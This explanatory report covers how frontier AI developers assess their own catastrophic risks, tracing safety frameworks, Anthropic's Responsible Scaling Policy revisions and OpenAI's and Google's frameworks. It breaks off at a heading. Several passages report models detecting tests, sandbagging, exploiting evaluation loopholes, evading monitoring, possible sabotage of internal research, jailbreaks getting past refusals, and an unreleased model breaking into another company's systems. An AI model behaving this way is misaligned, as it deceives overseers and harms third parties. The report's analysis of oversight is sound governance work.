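# How Frontier AI Developers Assess Their Own Risks and Engage with Regulation

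## What an internal risk assessment is and where safety frameworks came from

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as Zhipu. Before they release a new model, most of these companies check whether it could add to catastrophic risk, the risk of the gravest harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Each company and each law defines catastrophic risk somewhat differently. This check is an internal risk assessment, in which the company that built the model designs and runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. Most of the leading companies also publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic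 risks from their models.

The same companies lobby over the laws that would constrain them. In the United States, much of that lobbying concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. When the companies favour a rule, its critics often call it regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates, for example by shutting out smaller rivals.

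### Why the companies judge themselves

Regulators approve new drugs and aircraft before anyone can sell them. No comparable system developed for AI models, largely because the companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, points out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use and usually limit what they disclose about training data. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so outside scientists cannot simply build their own copy to check. Capabilities also improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

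Some governments test frontier models themselves, as the US does through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but most have little capacity to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

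So the job of assessing risks fell to the companies largely by default, and they have a conflict of interest. Many of the possible harms would affect third parties, while a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below the limits they have set. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of early 2026 there was no established mechanism for validating, before a model is released, its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

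### From a test score to a release decision

Other industries have long managed risk in a standard order, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept, before it has measured any. AI developers follow roughly this order, though Ziosi and colleagues think developers' emerging practices often fit badly with the established ones. One difference is that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, while AI safety frameworks typically do not.

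To illustrate the steps, suppose a developer called Tarn has just trained a model, Tarn-4, and wants to sell access to it. Tarn and all the figures about it below are invented.

**Choosing a threat.** Tarn starts with threat modelling, which means working out how a harm could come about. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the three most common threats were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, which could speed up AI progress). Some frameworks add misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Tarn chooses the biological threat and, with the help of virologists, writes a scenario in which someone with an undergraduate degree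 tries to grow and spread a known pathogen. The virologists think that most such people would fail in the laboratory, when an experiment goes wrong and they cannot work out why.

**Setting a capability threshold.** A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Tarn adopts similar wording. A capability threshold is a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage not rise by more than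 a few percentage points. They regard risk thresholds as more principled, but these are harder to apply. Tarn can test its model's abilities but has no comparable way to measure the likelihood of a biological attack.

**Testing the model.** The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes three common kinds of test in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, and Tarn ends up using all three.

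- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one. Tarn-3, which Tarn released without special safeguards, scored 41% on a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures. Tarn-4 scores 68%. Had it scored below Tarn-3, the assessment could have stopped here.
- A bottleneck assessment looks at the particular skill that experts believe holds attackers back. Professional virologists average 60% on the same questions, so Tarn-4 may well supply the missing skill.
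- A threat simulation has people act out a large part of the scenario. Tarn recruits 40 novices to carry out a harmless imitation of the laboratory work. Of the 20 who have only the internet, 3 finish. Of the 20 who also have Tarn-4, 8 finish.

**Comparing the result with the threshold.** A rise from 15% to 40% suggests meaningful help, but with groups this small, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 15% of the time even if the model made no difference. Tarn also never specified in its threshold what number counts as "meaningful". It therefore cannot show whether the model has crossed the threshold, and decides to act as if it has. In 2025, several real developers similarly applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had reached a threshold.

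**Choosing safeguards.** Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection against theft. Tarn trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that screens both questions and answers, and closes accounts that repeatedly try to get around these measures. It also secures the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. Using several independent layers of protection is called defence in depth. To test these layers, Tarn hires a red team, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. They send 500 dangerous requests, disguised in various ways. The model answers 40 of them and the filter catches 36 of those answers, so 4 of the 500 (0.8%) get through.

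**Arguing that the residual risk is acceptable.** Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Some companies, including Google DeepMind, present this argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. At Tarn's 0.8% rate, someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 55% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent. Tarn's safety case therefore also depends on the claims that a novice would need dozens of good answers and that Tarn would close the account well before then. Both are plausible, but the red team tested neither, and the 0.8% covers only the disguises the team thought of.

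**Sign-off and publication.** At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Tarn follows the same process. Its committee recommends releasing the model through Tarn's own servers, with the filter on and the weights private. The chief executive agrees, and Tarn publishes a summary of the tests alongside the model.

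Everyone at Tarn was honest, but the outcome still depended on judgements about how many novices to recruit, what "meaningful" means, and how much to trust the account monitoring. A company in a hurry could lean slightly towards release in each judgement without breaking its own policy. Firm numbers would leave less room for this. Under xAI's framework, for example, the company will deploy a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. But a pass mark on a question set may be only loosely related to whether anyone could build a weapon.

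### Two ways the tests can mislead

Tarn-4 scored 68% when the testers typed in each question once. With a search tool, several attempts and some extra training on laboratory problems, the same model might reach 80%. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and METR warns that evaluations may significantly understate what a model can do if testers don't make a dedicated effort at it. A model trained to decline dangerous questions will also seem to lack dangerous knowledge when tested, until someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, so developers often test a version with the refusals removed.

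Test errors mostly understate what a model can do. A model can easily score badly because the testers did not try hard enough, but it is hard to score well on a difficult exam by accident unless test questions have leaked into the training data. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Attackers can also keep improving their methods after release. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey address full elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do during testing.

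The other weakness, which pushing harder does not fix, is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is one more reason to distrust a low score on a biology exam. Test detection matters more for misalignment, because testers want to know what the model *will* do when nobody is checking, and good behaviour is much weaker evidence of that if the model has recognised the test. In 2025 Anthropic began examining models' internal computations for signs that they had noticed a test, but such methods were still uncommon in early 2026, and nobody had shown them to be competitive with ordinary evaluations.

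### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Companies publish three kinds of document about their models' risks, and news coverage often confuses them. The first, the safety framework, comes before any particular model. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply given safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a given threshold. The second, the system card, accompanies one model at its release and reports that model's tests and safeguards. In the invented case, Tarn's capability threshold belongs in its framework, and the test result of 8 novices out of 20 belongs in the system card.

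A risk report is broader than a system card. It presents a company's case for how much risk its models pose overall, including models used only inside the company. This internal deployment often begins weeks or months before any public release, and a model might sabotage the research it helps with during that time, before a system card appears on release day. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 and has also published a narrower report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

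METR reviewed the sabotage report and the February report's section on automated research. This makes it an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its risk arguments. Companies commonly redact reports, removing confidential material before publication, so readers may see less than the reviewer did. Reviewers also need the companies' cooperation, which further limits what their reviews can offer the public. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it discloses that these companies have also given it model access and usage credits.

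### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. At the summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

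METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic with detailed policies by the time of the next summit, in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced there on 21 May 2024 that sixteen organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Signatories would go ahead with a model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme would not develop or deploy it at all.

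That promise is strong on its face, but the commitments were voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds (with input from its home government "as appropriate") and judges whether it has met them. Signatories may also withhold details where publishing them would give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen Seoul signatories are not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine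 set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not), and eight give conditions for halting development.

Legislators now use these frameworks as a point of reference (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). They must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in a transparency report, which can form part of a system card (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers and bring in external evaluators.

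## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its unconditional commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first published safety framework. For more than two years, its best-known feature was a promise that if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, it would pause training or hold a model back until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0.

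The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, and Anthropic's web page on the policy (2026) still listed 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is well short of each threshold |
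| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that its security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the automated-research threshold and stated that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over external reviews |
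| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold and let fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

### How the promise worked

Anthropic built versions 1 and 2 of the policy on if-then commitments, and called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 applied to models that might help people of modest means make chemical or biological weapons, and added stronger protection against misuse and theft. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, intending to define them when it knew more.

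Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under this policy, if a new model could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, Anthropic could not release it until the ASL-3 filters against such requests were ready. If protections against theft were unfinished, Anthropic might also have had to stop training the model, since a stolen model is dangerous even if the company never sells it.

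Version 1 of the policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this exception and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund (2026) conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitments as binding.

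The policy never forced Anthropic to pause, so the best evidence of how it worked in practice is more mundane. In October 2024 the company listed, on an earlier edition of its policy page, four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it thought better, without updating the policy.
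- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. The missing elicitation techniques look the most serious, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model seem safe. In three of the four cases, the company changed the rule. It doubled the interval to six months, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and dropped the fixed margin as beyond current science. Each change is defensible, but Anthropic itself wrote the rules, found the breaches, judged their seriousness and revised the rules.

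Anthropic made larger changes as the harder requirements drew near. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. In mid-May it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. It explained that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk from novices with weapons. That explanation is reasonable, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, has also written that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Anthropic's compliance came from changing the standard.

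The policy still changed what the company did. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with much of Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Filters for weapons questions needed help from many departments with other priorities, including engineers to run the filters cheaply and staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. The published requirement settled disputes over whether to prioritize this work. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

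### What version 3 put in its place

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic recommends the second list to the industry but will not promise to follow it alone. It organises both lists by four capability thresholds, which version 3.4 defines roughly as follows.

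- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that might do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model could replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.
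- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- Automated research in key domains: models could replace large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

A revision after version 3.0 tightened the policy by lowering the threshold for novel weapons, which version 3.0 had set at harms far beyond those of COVID-19. The threshold therefore applies to more models. However, version 3 no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the omission.

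The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is widest for the most dangerous models. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. It also expects to meet the standard for misaligned AI, and firmly promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. For both, it recommends security at about the level that RAND, a research organisation, calls SL4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves. For automated research, it also recommends controls that would keep even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

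Some further promises depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safety. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

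The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Dive Into The Details* that Anthropic promises nothing for the case in which it has a close rival with worse safety measures, which he considers the most likely one. Karnofsky thinks the competitor promises do little good or harm, because a company rarely knows enough about its rivals' safeguards to tell which case applies. These promises may soon matter more, because Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by the future models it expects, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

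Anthropic has replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals on which it grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters since April. This is decent evidence that the Roadmap can lead Anthropic to finish difficult work early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and missing a goal would not oblige it to stop anything.

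The company must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The most recent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Each report has to explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their case relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

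The Trust is a group that can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Its first trustees included the head of RAND and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, according to a comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an external review of any risk report, and they approve the choice of reviewer. Without such a demand, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see almost everything. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the trustees could not veto a further loosening.

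### Would one company's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, one that no company can solve by acting alone. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Society faces the combined risk from all frontier developers, not just Anthropic's share of it.
2. If Anthropic paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.
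3. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. So a pause by Anthropic alone could leave the world less safe.
5. So Anthropic should not bind itself in advance to pause regardless of what others do.

The first step is hard to dispute. But a pause also removes the risk from Anthropic's own next model, and the harms in steps 2 and 3 have to outweigh that benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 9.75%. If one pauses, the world is worse off only if the other's risk rises from 5% to more than 9.75%, which is a large increase to attribute to one company's lost research and influence. If one of five such developers pauses, the risk from each of the other four would need to rise from 5% to only about 6.2%. So the argument gets stronger as the number of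 capable rivals grows. It is also stronger if the companies share blind spots, because one company's pause then removes less risk.

The argument also depends on the type of risk, and is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so Anthropic achieves little by withholding its own once a rival sells an equally capable one. But a misaligned Anthropic model would be just as dangerous whether or not a rival had released one too.

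Rivals also have to be close behind. A company with a long lead could pause and still be ahead, and Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay in that case. Anthropic also has to remain more careful than its rivals, even while it proceeds without safeguards that it considers necessary for the industry. If it releases similar models on a similar schedule with similar gaps in its safeguards, there is much less reason to prefer that it keep competing.

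Finally, the argument assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted wider action. Karnofsky expects that in the politics of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. No frontier company had tried it, so both views were guesses. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei (2026) presents as a voluntary step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It also paused general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

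The harm that a lone pause would do does not settle whether Anthropic should drop the promise. The old escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a rival went ahead without them. Version 3 goes further and allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first. The company also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it needed some other reason to act in February 2026.

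### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says the promise was distorting the company's judgement. The next safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thinks Anthropic could have achieved in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of having models that needed such protection within two years. Declaring that a model needed it would therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company actually made unreasonable decisions.

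He also found that impossible targets motivate people less than hard ones. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but with ASL-4 they seemed to have a choice between long shots and routine improvements, in the hope that the deadline would not come soon. He compares this to running a race, where he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

Karnofsky also argues that a company that paused as soon as it could no longer show that a risk was low would have no convincing evidence to present to governments or competitors. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint, because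 he believes that some companies close to the frontier would take advantage of a pause. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and he keeps a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

Mowshowitz relays a reply from a commenter called aysja, who argues that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure a model honestly when a pause depends on the result, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Karnofsky's account supports that conclusion at least as well as it supports his own. Any rule with serious consequences, including a law, would put the same pressure on whoever does the measuring, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer do it. Version 3 of the policy moves only part of the way toward outside measurement.

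Karnofsky writes in a personal capacity, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Readers can judge most of his arguments on their merits, but they have to take his word about the pressure inside the company.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that people had relied on Anthropic's promise. Some chose jobs or decided whether to support the company partly because of what it and its staff had said. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept the promise regardless of the consequences, and he thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not.

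Version 1 of the policy stated in large bold type that Anthropic would pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. When a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not back out of later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

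Anthropic's staff have answered in different ways. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were and never promised that they would stay there. Drake Thomas considers that exchange a bad example but concedes that the company and many employees, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was less apologetic, telling TIME that for Anthropic to stop training models "wouldn't actually help anyone".

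The critics have the better case about what Anthropic promised. The company reserved the right to amend the policy, but a reader in 2023 could fairly expect amendments to adjust the thresholds and safeguards, not to remove the rule that connected them to a pause. It is harder to establish how much people relied on the promise, since much of the evidence comes from recollections of private conversations. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people hold the company to account for having made the promise.

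Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" in the new policy and write "intending" instead. Karnofsky replies that revising the policy is far from effortless, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. That difficulty gives some protection against casual changes, but it is not much help to somebody deciding whether to rely on a safeguard for three years.

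Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind competitors, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They also praise the company for leaving its existing safeguards in place and for reporting on models used only internally, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way.

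They still think that Anthropic is largely assessing itself, and that it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. In response to Anthropic's collective-action argument, they say that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have been lobbying harder for it. They also worry that the many developers that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now copy the weaker promise without adding the risk reports and public goals that came with it.

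## How OpenAI, Google, Meta and others compare, on paper and under inspection

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Google also takes rivals' safeguards into account, with fewer conditions. The companies' frameworks otherwise differ considerably, especially in how they treat models used only inside the company.

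Most comparisons of these companies rely on what they publish. In early 2026, METR examined the models that four of them were using internally. That is better evidence, although the companies had some control over what METR could report.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

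Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The threshold determines when safeguards have to be ready. OpenAI can finish building a High model before its misuse filters work, as long as it protects the model from theft and doesn't release it. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Version 2 does not specify which safeguards would be adequate, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified them.

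OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was still planning to revise the framework. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first Critical one.

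Whether OpenAI followed its own policy depends on whether the controls it announced in August count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI evidently thinks they do. Outsiders had no prior definition to check them against, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant for the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, shows the company still testing for the same three categories.

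OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive on whether to release a model, has little power. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair, can reappoint members when their one-year terms end, and can make decisions without the group. The board is the only internal check that does not answer to management. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

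In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its announcement described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

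For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the new framework's three risk tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. So OpenAI did not adopt stricter thresholds in these areas, despite the lower bar for harm. The loss-of-control tiers are new, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. The framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and the company thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand.

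### Google DeepMind's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. It has set such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for automated AI research.

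Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

Google tests each new frontier model before its first public release. These early-warning evaluations are meant to show when a model is approaching a critical level, so Google sets an alert threshold some distance below that level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 70 on some test corresponds to the critical level and that models gain about 10 points between full assessments. An alert at 60 would then be just early enough. If models started gaining 20 points, Google would have to test more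 often or lower the alert to 50.

When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may just update the alert threshold. If the model has reached the level, Google develops safeguards, tests them, and writes a safety case. It releases the model only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google can skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the same governance function agrees.

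For automated research, Google also looks at whether its own research has sped up. It reasons that attackers may try harder than its testers to get weapons advice out of a model, but nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to get AI research out of one. So if Google's research has not sped up, the model probably can't speed it up. This avoids much of the problem of tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, but Google may not learn that a model has crossed the threshold until the acceleration has begun. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

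Google discloses much less about who makes these decisions. The framework's section on governance is one paragraph long and names no committee or executive. In August 2026, about 90 people who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models were due to move from Google DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The move could make the assessors more independent of the researchers who build the models, but it could also put them under managers whose job is to protect Google's standing with governments. Outsiders have no good way to tell which effect it will have without knowing which body approves a release.

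### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Chinese practice

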